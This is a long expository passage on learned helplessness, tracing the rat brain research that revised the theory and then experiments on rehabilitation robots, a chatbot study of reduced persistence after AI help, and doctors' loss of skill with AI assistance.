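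The trials could also underestimate the harm from care, because they measure only the abilities that residents regain. A woman whose carers have dressed her for three years may have lost the ability to dress herself through disuse. If she can't regain it during a trial, the results will wrongly suggest that her carers didn't contribute to her dependence.

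## The brain research that reversed the theory, 1998–2026

In the nursing-home trials, researchers changed what carers did and then looked for changes in the residents. Researchers working with rats could intervene more directly, by switching off part of a rat's brain while the rat could control a shock, or stimulating that part while it could not. Steven Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado did most of this work, and by 2016 the results had convinced him and Seligman that their theory was backwards.

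### A wheel that works and a wheel that doesn't

*Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes the laboratory's usual procedure. A rat sits in a small plastic box with a wheel at the front. Its tail sticks out at the back, taped to a rod and fitted with electrodes. The rat receives 100 shocks, about a minute apart, and can end each one by turning the wheel with its front paws. A quarter turn is enough at first. As the rat gets faster, it has to turn the wheel further, up to four full turns, so it can't end a shock just by knocking the wheel as it struggles.

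A second, yoked rat gets the same shocks, but turning its wheel has no effect on them. A third rat stays in its cage. A day later, all three take the harder escape test from the 1970s, where they must cross a box and come back to end a shock.

The yoking is stricter than in the 1967 dog experiments because each rat has its own partner. Experimenters use shock because it allows exact matching. They can start and stop it instantly for two animals at once, which is hardly possible with bullying or confinement.

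### Serotonin cells in the brainstem

The dorsal raphe nucleus is a cluster of cells in the brainstem. In a rat, it has about 30,000 cells, and roughly a third of them make serotonin, a chemical messenger. The serotonin they release increases fear in the amygdala and inhibits escape in the periaqueductal grey, a region that organises defence. They also supply serotonin to the striatum, which animals need for learning what their actions achieve. A large release of serotonin could therefore make a rat more afraid, less likely to try to escape and slower to learn that escape is possible.

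Experiments published in 1998 showed that inescapable shock raised serotonin levels in the raphe nucleus and that escapable shock did not. Later measurements found that levels also rose at the start of escapable shock but soon fell, while in the yoked rats they stayed high throughout the session.

Baratta and colleagues describe several experiments which suggest that this was the cause of helplessness and not a side effect. Rats did not become passive after inescapable shock if researchers had destroyed their raphe nucleus, or had given them a drug to quieten its serotonin cells, either during the shocks or just before the later test. Researchers also used a drug to stimulate these cells in rats that had received no shock, and the rats later behaved as if they had been through inescapable shock. These rats had never failed to control anything, so they can't have learned that their actions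 were useless.

### Where information about control comes from

To find out whether it has control, an animal has to compare how often the shock stops when it turns the wheel with how often the shock stops when it doesn't. The raphe nucleus can't make this comparison because it doesn't receive the necessary signals about movement and touch. Another part of the brain must make the comparison and send the result to the raphe nucleus.

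Uncontrollable shock might excite the raphe nucleus more strongly than controllable shock, as the original theory would suggest, or control might inhibit it. Maier's group therefore looked at the regions that excite the nucleus during stress. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit* reports on one of them, the lateral habenula, in three groups of 12 rats. Its cells that connect to the raphe nucleus were more active after shock than in rats left in their cages, whether or not the shocked rats had been able to stop the shock. Researchers found the same for the other inputs they measured, so none of these inputs responded specifically to a lack of control.

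The remaining possibility was inhibition. Nearly all the direct input from the cortex to the raphe nucleus comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, which lies at the front of the brain near the midline. The fibres from this area are excitatory, but most end on small cells that inhibit neighbouring serotonin cells. More activity in the medial prefrontal cortex therefore makes the serotonin cells less active.

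In an experiment published in 2009, Baratta and others injected a fluorescent dye into the raphe nucleus. The dye travelled backwards along the fibres and marked the prefrontal cells they came from. After a session of shocks, more of the marked cells showed signs of activity in rats with a working wheel than in their yoked partners.

### Silencing and stimulating the prefrontal cortex

In 2005, Amat, Baratta and colleagues tested whether the pathway's activity mattered by injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences brain cells, into the prefrontal cortex before the shocks. Rats with a working wheel still learned to turn it as well as usual and stopped their shocks just as fast. But they got no benefit from this control. Their serotonin cells responded as strongly as those of yoked rats, and they were just as bad at escaping the next day.

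Silencing the area of the cortex that compares actions with outcomes made no difference to the yoked rats, so their passivity did not depend on it. If they had become passive by working out that nothing helps, silencing this area should have protected them, because they couldn't have worked it out. This is the best answer to a possible defence of the original theory. On that defence, a rat with the area silenced doesn't notice that turning the wheel works, so it might conclude that it is helpless and become passive for the reason Maier and Seligman first gave. Some other area might conceivably have registered the yoked rats' lack of control.

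Three years later, Amat and colleagues did the reverse, using a drug to stimulate the prefrontal cortex of yoked rats during the shocks. These rats couldn't stop the shocks by turning their wheel, and they received every shock their partners did. Yet their serotonin cells responded only weakly, and the next day they escaped normally.

Control might also help by signaling safety. A rat that has just turned the wheel is about to have a minute without shock, so the feel of turning it could become a safety signal and reduce the animal's total fear. Weiss and others had shown that a light or tone at the end of each shock protects yoked animals too. Maier's group compared the two effects in 2008. Damage to the prefrontal cortex removed only the benefit of control, and damage to the insula, another area of cortex, removed only the benefit of safety signals. The two effects therefore work through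 different parts of the brain in rats, though a person might gain from either, as Schulz's retirement-home residents seemed to gain from knowing when a visitor would come.

### How one session protects a rat for weeks

Amat and colleagues used the same drug to study immunization against later shocks. Their rats had a session with a working wheel on day 1, inescapable shock in a different apparatus on day 8, and the escape test on day 9. The researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex at different points in this sequence. They injected other rats with anisomycin, which stops cells from making new proteins and so interferes with lasting changes in the brain.

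| When the rats got the injection | Muscimol (silences cells) | Anisomycin (blocks new proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the session with control, day 1 | No protection | No protection |
| Straight after that session | Protected | Partly protected |
| Before the inescapable shock, day 8 | No protection | Protected |
| Before the escape test, day 9 | Protected | Not tried |

The rats needed a working prefrontal cortex both while they had control and later when they had none, but they needed to make new proteins there only around the time of the first session. This is consistent with the rats storing something in the prefrontal cortex on day 1 and using it on day 8. Anisomycin has effects besides blocking protein production, but if it had merely dampened the cells, it should have acted like muscimol, and it didn't. *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase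 in the prefrontal cortex* identifies one of the molecules involved, an enzyme that helps strengthen connections between cells.

The groups had only about eight rats each, but the serotonin measurements agreed with the behaviour. In rats that had been able to control shock a week earlier, inescapable shock raised serotonin only as much as escapable shock normally does. Amat and colleagues suggested that the memory of control leads the prefrontal cortex to suppress the serotonin cells even when the rat has no control, and called this something like an "illusion of control".

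The protection also extends to defeat by another rat. A rat placed with a larger, aggressive one inevitably loses, and afterwards it avoids company and is bad at escaping shock. Rats that had turned a working wheel a week before losing did not show these effects. The two experiences took place on different floors of the building with different experimenters, so there was little to remind the rats of the wheel. In another experiment, a session with control at 35 days old, during adolescence, still protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, when they were adults.

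Control can also make rats more persistent. Baratta and colleagues describe a contest in which three or four rats compete for a single warm spot on a cold floor. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed the others away more often and kept the spot longer. Yoked rats did no worse than rats that had never been shocked. Having control had therefore improved the rats' performance, which is easier to explain if control is what the animals learn.

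The researchers also found that stimulating the prefrontal cortex during inescapable shock immunized the rats, but stimulating it without any shocks did not. The prefrontal cells seem to have to be active while something bad is happening for this protection to develop. Baratta and colleagues infer that a person who has had only good experiences may be unable to gain it, which matters for anyone cared for by an AI that prevents all harm.

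That inference goes well beyond the experiment, and one of their own findings complicates it. A single dose of ketamine protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock a month later. Ketamine stimulates the same prefrontal cells and strengthens their connection to the raphe nucleus. If it can do this in a rat that isn't under stress, adversity is not always necessary, at least when a drug stimulates these cells.

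### What the 2016 theory says

Maier and Seligman wrote in *Learned helplessness at fifty* (2016) that "the original theory got it backward". In their revised theory, prolonged aversive events make an animal passive and anxious without any learning, because they activate the serotonin cells of the raphe nucleus. If the animal has control, a circuit that includes the medial prefrontal cortex detects it, and the prefrontal cortex then suppresses those cells. They also proposed that this experience of control alters the connection between the two areas, so that later aversive events trigger the suppression even if the animal can't control them.

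Three other psychologists, Minor, Dess and Overmier, had proposed a similar reversal in 1991. Overmier had originally found the effect with Seligman. But the old and new theories predicted the same behaviour in the standard experiment, and nobody could choose between them until researchers could observe and alter brain activity.

The revised theory keeps the original definition of control and the claim that animals are sensitive to whether outcomes depend on what they do. Expectations still matter, but the important one is now the expectation of control, which Maier and Seligman think comes from the altered pathway between the prefrontal cortex and the raphe nucleus. A rat that has stopped shocks by turning a wheel treats a new threat as something it can deal with.

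Rats that have never been shocked learn to escape in the test, although the theory treats passivity as the default. Maier and Seligman attribute this to serotonin building up gradually over a series of shocks. These rats learn to cross the box within two or three trials, before the level is high enough to stop them. A yoked rat comes to the test with its serotonin cells already oversensitive, so the first shocks produce a large release.

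The revised theory treats passivity as a reaction to prolonged aversive events, so good things that arrive regardless of what one does, such as free food, should not trigger it. Seligman and Maier had originally predicted that they would. The new prediction fits the weak and conflicting results of the experiments on pigeons and rats better than the original, but it doesn't explain why the mice swam badly after uncontrollable food.

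### Why helplessness fades and protection lasts

The brain research offers an explanation of why most of the dogs of 1967 had recovered after two days. It involves 5-HT1A, a receptor on serotonin cells that slows a cell down when there is a lot of serotonin around it. Inescapable shock keeps serotonin so high for so long that the receptors stop responding properly. The cells then release large amounts of serotonin in response to even minor provocation, which in one experiment was five minutes with a young rat.

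The receptors recover within a few days, and the passivity ends at about the same time.

In the experiments by Amat and colleagues, some rats received inescapable shock on both day 1 and day 8. On day 8, their serotonin cells responded as strongly as those of rats that had spent day 1 in their cages. Only the cells of rats that had been able to control the shock on day 1 showed a different response a week later. These results show no sign that rats learn something lasting about being helpless.

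The receptor can't explain everything, however, because some of the dogs were still helpless a week later. Those dogs had taken more shocks in the box while failing to escape, which may have prolonged the reaction. Or the dogs may, after all, have learned something that rats don't learn in a single session.

### Habits, and why female rats gained nothing

Animals can learn an action in two ways. In goal-directed learning, the animal learns that the action causes a result, and does it less if the result stops depending on the action or loses its value. In habit learning, a situation comes to trigger the action, and the animal keeps doing it even when it no longer achieves anything. In rats, goal-directed learning depends on part of the medial prefrontal cortex and the inner part of the dorsal striatum. Habits depend on the outer part of the striatum and on sensory and motor areas of the cortex.

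A rat can learn to turn the wheel using either the inner or the outer part of its striatum, but only learning that uses the inner part protects it from later passivity. When researchers blocked the inner part in male rats, the rats turned the wheel just as efficiently but later became passive, as if their shocks had been inescapable. Blocking the outer part, which the habit system uses, did not reduce the protection.

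Nearly all of this research used males. When the Colorado researchers eventually tested females, they found that control did not protect them. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males, but afterwards they were as fearful, as unsociable and as bad at escaping as their yoked partners. Control did not immunize them or reduce the response of their serotonin cells.

The researchers found that the females were using the habit system. When they switched that system off, the females had to use goal-directed learning to master the wheel, and control then protected them. Dopamine, another chemical messenger, may explain the difference. Its level in the prefrontal cortex rose briefly in males during escapable shock, but in females it stayed high throughout the session and afterwards. Too much dopamine there is known to impair the prefrontal cortex and favour habits. A drug that blocked one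 type of dopamine receptor in this area shifted the females to goal-directed learning, and control then protected them as well.

This result strengthens the case for the circuit, because the researchers could predict what would restore the benefit. It also makes it risky to say that control protects animals in general, since control protected only the male rats, and for decades only males had been studied. The task may be partly responsible. Rewards that come at intervals encourage habits more than rewards that depend on the number of responses, and Baratta and colleagues say that the wheel task resembles the first kind. Females might learn a different task in a goal-directed way and benefit from control. Nobody knows whether women and men differ in a similar way.

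Baratta and colleagues suggest that therapists, parents and teachers should try to improve thinking rather than habits. They call this extension to people speculative, and it is, since a rat turning a wheel is very different from a patient arguing with her own gloomy thoughts. The old people Baltes observed seemed to wash and dress in a fixed order from long habit. If people are like rats in this respect, such routines could preserve a skill without making anyone better at coping with stress.

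### Stress that control does not relieve

Shock is still stressful for rats that can control it. Their stress hormones rise as high and stay raised for as long as those of rats that can't stop the shock. Heart rate and other automatic reactions don't depend on control either, nor do many changes in the immune system. Control makes rats less afraid of places where they have been shocked, but they still freeze as much as other rats at the smell of a predator.

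The circuit gives a reason for this. Control works through the connections of the prefrontal cortex, so it should change only reactions that the prefrontal cortex can influence. The raphe nucleus has little or no effect on the part of the hypothalamus that starts the hormone response, and, as expected, control does not change that response. Researchers do not fully agree on which reactions control affects. In 2016 Maier and Seligman included a reduced liking for sweet tastes among the effects that control prevents, but Baratta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it occurs with or without control.

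Other circuits may also register control. In *Paraventricular nucleus CRH neurons encode stress controllability and regulate defensive behavior selection*, Daviu, Füzesi and colleagues studied cells in the hypothalamus that help start the hormone response. These cells became more active just before an animal fled from a looming shadow. They also responded differently to controllable and uncontrollable stress, and this affected how the animals later defended themselves in unrelated surroundings. So even if blood hormone levels are the same, cells at the start of the hormone system seem to carry information about control. The pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the raphe nucleus is probably only part of the explanation, though it is the best-understood part.

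### An animal's belief about how controllable the world is

Some researchers have tried to describe helplessness as a calculation. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, review mathematical models of how animals learn from rewards and threats. In one family of models, the animal builds up a picture of its surroundings, which can include a general estimate of how much good and bad events depend on what it does. In a new place, this estimate serves as a prior belief, which is what the animal assumes before it has any evidence about that place. The belief affects how much the animal explores, since exploring is of little use where nothing is likely to work.

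An invented example shows how such a belief could make one rat give up sooner than another. A shock starts in an unfamiliar box. If the box is controllable, each attempt to escape ends the shock with probability 0.4, and waiting for the same time ends it with probability 0.1. If the box is uncontrollable, the probability is 0.1 either way. A rat that thinks the box is controllable with probability *p* should expect an attempt to improve its chance of relief by 0.3 × *p*. If an attempt is worth the effort only when it improves that chance by at least 0.06, the rat will try as long as *p* is at least 0.2.

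Each failed attempt lowers *p*, because failure is more likely in an uncontrollable box (0.9) than in a controllable one (0.6). By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities,

new *p* = 0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*))

| Belief on entering the box | After one failure | After four failures | Attempts before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 0.15 | – | – | 0 |

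All three rats are in the same box, and each behaves sensibly given what it believes. The rat that starts at 0.9 will probably find the way out. The rat that starts at 0.15 never tries, and it learns nothing by waiting, because a shock that ends by itself is equally likely in both kinds of box. If somebody pushed it into one successful attempt, its belief would rise to about 0.41, and it would keep trying on its own. Seligman and his colleagues did something similar when they dragged helpless dogs over the barrier. But the dogs needed between 20 and 50 drags, far more than such a calculation suggests, so something besides a low estimate of their chances must have held them back.

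Both versions of the helplessness theory fit into this scheme. In the original, animals start with a fairly high belief in control, and inescapable shock lowers it. In the revision, the belief starts low when shocks are prolonged, and success raises it. Lloyd and Dayan add that evolution might have provided ready-made reactions to danger because an animal in mortal danger rarely has time to experiment, so an inborn response can be safer than working out the best one. Their account also fits the results on habits. The simpler kind of learning they link to habits stores only how good an action or a place has proved to be. It includes no estimate of control, so a rat that learned to turn the wheel this way would have nothing general to carry over to the next threat.

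### Were the rats expecting control?

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a Chinese commentary on the revision, argues that the rat experiments are about a different phenomenon and can't show that human helplessness is unlearned. A laboratory rat has lived in a cage and has probably never learned to expect control over anything important, so it has no such expectation to lose. People do, and the commentary argues that losing it, for example by failing one examination after another, is the essence of learned helplessness. The commentary also says it is still unclear whether the prefrontal cortex receives equally strong input during escapable and inescapable shock.

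Dogs raised in cages had become helpless much more easily than others, which supports the point about experience. The other dogs may have had an expectation of control that took longer to destroy. It is equally possible that ordinary life had immunized them, as the revised theory holds.

The commentary proposes a new experiment in which animals control a stressor for a long period and then lose that control for a long period, with yoked and unshocked animals for comparison. Immunization experiments already use roughly this order, and they found that having control first protected animals from becoming helpless. But those animals had only one session with a wheel and one of inescapable shock, while a person entering a nursing home has managed their own life for years. Rats that had controlled their surroundings for months and then lost that control for months would be a better model of that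 person, and the existing experiments don't show how such rats would behave.

The revision has also been slow to change how people write about helplessness. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, describe the raphe and prefrontal circuit in detail, yet still say experiments have shown that helplessness is learned. They propose that people could also learn controllability, by practising problem-solving and noticing what their actions achieve. This is close to what Maier and Seligman would recommend, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis, not as a treatment that has passed a trial.

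### Control in the human brain

Researchers can't silence part of a healthy person's brain with an injection, so most human studies use a scanner to measure brain activity while people have or lack control over something unpleasant. *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports on 21 people with a phobia of snakes. One signal warned them that a video of snakes might follow, and another showed whether they could prevent it. They then pressed a button as fast as possible when a target appeared. If they had control, a fast enough press replaced the video with a harmless mark. Otherwise, the video appeared half the time whatever they did.

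The researchers kept adjusting the speed required so that people escaped the snakes equally often in both conditions, which serves the same purpose as yoking. When people had control, they felt less anxious while waiting, and the lower middle part of their prefrontal cortex was more active. Control over videos of fish, which frightened nobody, did not have this effect, although people pressed the button just as keenly. This agrees with the finding in rats that the pathway becomes active when control and something aversive occur together. Greater activity in this prefrontal area was also associated with lower activity in the amygdala.

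*Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* (2021) reported that several brain regions that react to threats reacted less when people had control, which supports the same general account. In other experiments, people felt less intense pain when they had, or thought they had, some control over it.

These studies show that control changes how people respond while a threat is present or approaching. They provide much less evidence about passivity. None of them shows that raised prefrontal activity makes people more likely to act a day later, or that having control protects them from a new misfortune a week later. Researchers have suggested that a region towards the front of the human cingulate cortex corresponds to the prefrontal area studied in rats, but this isn't certain. Even if they are right, only a small fraction of the cells there, perhaps 5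 per cent, are likely to connect to the raphe nucleus, and a scanner can't distinguish them from neighbouring cells.

Recent reviews therefore still rest mainly on the Colorado experiments. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* (2024) treats the pathway as a leading example of how an experience can make an animal more resilient, and notes that the evidence comes from male rodents. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* (2026) explains the effect of control largely through the 2005 silencing experiment. The evidence that passivity is the default and control is learned is strong for male rats given an hour or two of shocks, because researchers have both removed the effect of control and produced it artificially. For people, especially those who have lacked control over their lives for years without much pain, the revised theory is a well-founded hypothesis that no experiment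 has yet tested directly.

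## Experiments on people helped by machines, 2007–2026

A machine can give everyone the same help and record how hard each person works while getting it, which researchers could hardly do with nursing-home carers. By the 2000s, engineers could do this with rehabilitation robots, and they found that patients often made less effort when the robot gave more help.

### Robots that move a patient's arm or leg

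After a stroke or spinal cord injury, people can regain some movement by practising it many times. Therapists often hold the weak arm or leg and help it move, and a robot can do the same for longer. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer (2009), in *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury*, give several reasons for helping. It stretches stiff muscles, makes walking practice safe, and keeps up the morale of people who can't yet finish a movement alone. One stroke patient asked them, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

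But patients sometimes made less effort when robots helped them. People with partial spinal cord injuries used 60 per cent less energy when a stiff robot moved their legs than when therapists helped them walk. Stroke patients who practised reaching with a more flexible robot let it do most of the work of lifting their arm. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer proposed the "Slacking Hypothesis", that a robot could slow recovery if it leads patients to make less effort.

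Much of this work came from the group of David Reinkensmeyer, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026), he defines slacking as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small, rather than as laziness.

### How effort drains away

His group's model has two parts. From one movement to the next, people keep only a fraction of their last effort, and they add a correction for their last error:

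next effort = *f* × last effort + *g* × last error

The fraction *f* is below 1, so effort falls unless errors keep raising it. Suppose *f* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.3, with effort and error measured as percentages of the force a movement needs. A patient practising alone settles at an effort of 60 and an error of 40, because 0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 60. If a robot then supplies whatever force is missing, the error is zero and each effort is 80 per cent of the one before.

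| Stage | Patient's effort (100 = all the force needed) |
|---|---|
| Practising alone | 60 |
| 1st movement after the robot removes all error | 48 |
| 2nd | 38 |
| 5th | 20 |
| 10th | 6 |
| 1st movement after the robot stops helping | 33 |
| 2nd | 47 |
| 4th | 57 |

With the robot's help, the patient's effort halves about every three movements, although her arm keeps moving perfectly. When the robot stops, errors return and her effort recovers much faster than it fell. In this model, she loses the practice she came for but does not become helpless like Seligman and Maier's dogs, since she works again as soon as work is necessary.

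Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, tested the idea on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed one leg upwards as it swung forward, with a force of about 6 per cent of body weight, which made them step too high. They learned to resist the push within tens of steps. The researchers had estimated *f* from earlier experiments of this kind at 0.76 on average, though it varied a lot from person to person.

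The robot then helped by cancelling part of its own push. It gave more help after large errors and otherwise let the help fade. According to the model, the help has to fade faster than the person's own effort. Otherwise, the person eases off first and the robot supplies the missing effort.

With the settings the researchers calculated, the robot's help would drop to about 40 per cent of its strength from one step to the next if there was no error. Once they had also programmed the robot to ignore the normal variation in people's steps, its help faded to nothing and people learned to resist the whole push. The researchers then tried a setting for four of the walkers at which the help kept 90 per cent of its strength from one step to the next. The robot ended up cancelling 62, 88, 99 and 117 per cent of the push, and these people learned much less about resisting it.

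The walkers were healthy and the "impairment" was a push that lasted a few minutes, so the experiment shows how a machine can take over a task but not how a stroke patient recovers. Emken and colleagues mention a suggestion that rigid help could put the spinal cord into a state of "learned helplessness". That stretches the term, because nothing unpleasant happens to the patient. A robot that moves a leg along the same path whatever the patient does is more like the carer who brings breakfast every morning, because in both cases the person's effort has almost no effect on the result.

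Attention also affects how much people slack. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011), 13 stroke patients followed a moving dot with their weak arm while a robot helped hold the arm up. They carried about half of the arm's weight themselves. When they also had to watch for symbols in the corners of the screen, they carried about a quarter and their errors doubled. A beep that sped up as the error grew brought their effort almost back to its earlier level while they still watched for symbols, so their muscles had been capable of the work.

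People helped by a machine don't always slack. In *Selective control of gait subtasks in robotic gait training*, a robot helped stroke survivors and healthy people lift a foot clear of the ground. The researchers expected both groups to come to rely on it, but neither did. A screen showed the stroke survivors how well they were doing at each step, which may have kept them working. The healthy people had no such display in most trials, but they had only 50 steps of continuous help, perhaps too few for reliance to develop.

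### Does less help mean better recovery?

If slacking slows recovery, patients should do better with a robot that helps only as much as they need. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* (Choudhuri, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 randomized trials in which two groups did similar exercises but had different kinds or amounts of help. These five trials with stroke patients are the most relevant. The gains are on a 66-point scale of arm movement, except in the fourth row, which uses a 54-point scale.

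| What the robot did | Patients | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Helped as needed, or gave constant help | 19 and 19 | 4.0 and 2.0 |
| Gave enough help for 82% success, or for 55% | 15 and 15 | 2.7 and 2.2 (not significant) |
| Helped in every session, or in half of them | 7 and 6 | 9.1 and 5.8 |
| Moved the arm and hand when brain signals showed that the patient was trying, or regardless | 16 and 14 | 3.4 and 0.35 |
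| Opened the hand when the patient imagined opening it, or regardless | 55 and 19 | 4.7 and 2.7 (not significant) |

The first trial supports helping only as needed. But Frullo, Elinger and colleagues (2017) tried something similar with 14 patients in *Effects of Assist-As-Needed Upper Extremity Robotic Therapy after Incomplete Spinal Cord Injury*, and Choudhuri and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups. The third trial goes against the simple version of the slacking hypothesis, because patients who had more help improved more, though there were only 13 of them. A hand too weak to open may get little useful practice without help.

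The last two trials tested whether it matters that help depends on the patient's effort. The machine moved one group's hands in response to the patients' attempts to move them, and the other group's hands whether or not the patients were trying. The smaller trial found a very large advantage for help that depended on effort, and the larger one found no clear advantage, so it remains uncertain how much this matters for recovering movement.

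Choudhuri and colleagues pooled nine of the trials and found that the groups with the more active or better-adjusted help improved by 0.43 standard deviations more than the other groups. The confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.86, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. They left out trials that compared active with passive patients because the two groups would differ in effort. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the review can't show how much harm slacking does.

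Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative, and both fit his theory. One used an early robot for walking therapy that had nothing to stop patients from slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive.

The largest trial of robot training for the arm involved 770 stroke patients, according to *Evaluation of the enhanced upper limb therapy programme*. *Economic evaluation of robot-assisted training versus an enhanced upper limb therapy programme* reports no evidence that 12 weeks with the robot improved arm function more than usual care. Twelve weeks of practising everyday tasks with a therapist was also no better than usual care on the main measure, though it was better on several others. Slacking by patients may partly explain the robot's poor results, but the therapist's help had disappointing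 results too.

### Three experiments with a chatbot

Rehabilitation robots help with movements that patients find hard or impossible. A chatbot can also do things that its user is able to do, like the experimenter who placed jigsaw pieces for nursing-home residents. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues tested what happens when such help stops. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans, recruited and paid through a website.

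In the first experiment, 354 people were given 15 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. For the first 12, about half of them could use GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a panel beside the problem. The model had already been given the problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The panel then disappeared without warning, and this group did the last three problems alone. The others worked alone throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and neither skipping nor mistakes affected their pay.

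On the last three problems, people who had been given the AI solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

The way people were excluded from the analysis could by itself have produced the whole difference between these figures. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with the AI could pass the second test without knowing any arithmetic. As a result, the analysis left out only 6 of the 191 people with the AI but 43 of the 163 without it, and many of those 43 were probably bad at fractions. In the worst case, if all the people left out had solved none of the last three problems, the averages would have been about 55 per cent with the AI and 54 per cent without it.

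Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy questions alone. The researchers excluded people based only on these questions and an attention check, which removed about 12 per cent of each group. People without the AI now also had a panel, which showed worked solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point as the AI group's panel.

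The difference shrank but did not disappear. People who had been given the AI solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 50 experiments. They also skipped 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 7 per cent, but chance could easily explain that difference.

At the end, people in the AI group said how they had used it.

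| How people used the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Group without the AI) | – | 77% | 7% |

The losses were concentrated among people who took answers from the AI. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had the AI, which suggests that the kind of help matters. But people chose how to use it, and the third row shows how much that choice can distort the comparison. People who ignored the AI had much the same experience as the group without it, yet their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with. Likewise, some of those who took answers may have been less interested from the start. The groups did not differ significantly on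 the three easy problems, which were too easy to reveal much about persistence.

The third experiment tested reading instead of fractions. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. One group had the AI for five questions, and then both groups answered three alone. People who had been given the AI got 76 per cent right, compared with 89 per cent for the others. They skipped 8 per cent, compared with 1 per cent, and this time the difference in skipping was statistically significant. The researchers counted an answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

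The experiments are good evidence that getting ready answers for a few minutes can make people do worse immediately afterwards. The evidence that people also give up more is weaker, because the best-designed fractions experiment did not clearly show it. Each session lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test followed at once, so the effect might fade within hours or build up over years of use. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, but a stronger model would hardly have changed these results, because GPT-5 already had the right answers.

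### Lost practice, changed expectations or helplessness

Several things could have caused the drop, the simplest being lost practice. Before the fractions test, people without the AI had worked through about a dozen problems, one of which was identical to the first test problem. People who had copied answers had missed most of that practice. The reading questions all had the same form, so practice may have helped there too, although five questions is not much practice.

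Lost practice explains mistakes better than it explains skipping. In all three experiments, the gap in skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, about half of the gap in correct answers would still come from problems they tried and got wrong.

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the skipping. The first is that someone who has just had answers in seconds may come to expect problems to take seconds, so two minutes with pencil and paper feels like more work than it did before. The second is that someone who hasn't struggled with a problem doesn't find out that she can solve it. The experiments tested neither explanation. The first resembles the robot model, in which a patient's effort falls while a machine keeps errors at zero and recovers once errors return. If that is what happened, people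 should have gone back to normal after a few more problems alone, but three problems are too few to tell.

People may also have been annoyed, since losing a machine that answers everything is worse than losing a panel of worked examples. Some may have skipped problems because they no longer saw the point of a dull task, and their pay was the same either way. Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness would also predict less effort from the AI group, who had been getting right answers with hardly any work.

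Learned helplessness fits these results worst. People with the AI had almost complete control, because they got an answer whenever they asked, and nothing unpleasant had happened to them. They also lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem, whereas a dog that lies still keeps getting shocks. The 2016 theory gives even less reason to expect helplessness, because the task involved no prolonged stress. Learned dependency fits better, because asking brought a reward every time.

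A yoked design could separate these possibilities. One person would ask the AI for answers, and a partner would see the same answers at the same moments without asking. If both did equally badly later, seeing the answers would be enough to cause the drop. If only the person who asked did badly, the habit of asking would be a better explanation.

### Doctors and students

Longer studies are more relevant to daily life, but most have weaker designs. Two education studies are exceptions. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to guide students partly prevented the harm. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework also did worse later. Both results are consistent with students getting less practice when AI gives them the answer.

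The most worrying evidence concerns experts. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at several centres who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors used an AI that points out possible growths in some procedures but not in others. The main result, according to *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), was that after several months of routine work with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in significantly fewer of the procedures they did without it.

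These doctors were already trained, and their patients' health depended on the work they were doing. But the study was observational and had no random comparison group, so what looked like lost skill may have been a change in the patients or a busier workload over those months. If the AI was responsible, the doctors may have practised searching less, or they may have got used to waiting for a signal on the screen. The habit of waiting would be easier to reverse, so a test after a month without the AI could help to show which it was.

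Margondai and colleagues mention a similar finding about navigation. People who had relied more on GPS had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way without it, and a three-year follow-up was consistent with this. But people with a poor sense of direction also have more reason to use GPS, so poor spatial memory could be both a cause and a result of relying on it.

### What people ask AI to do for them

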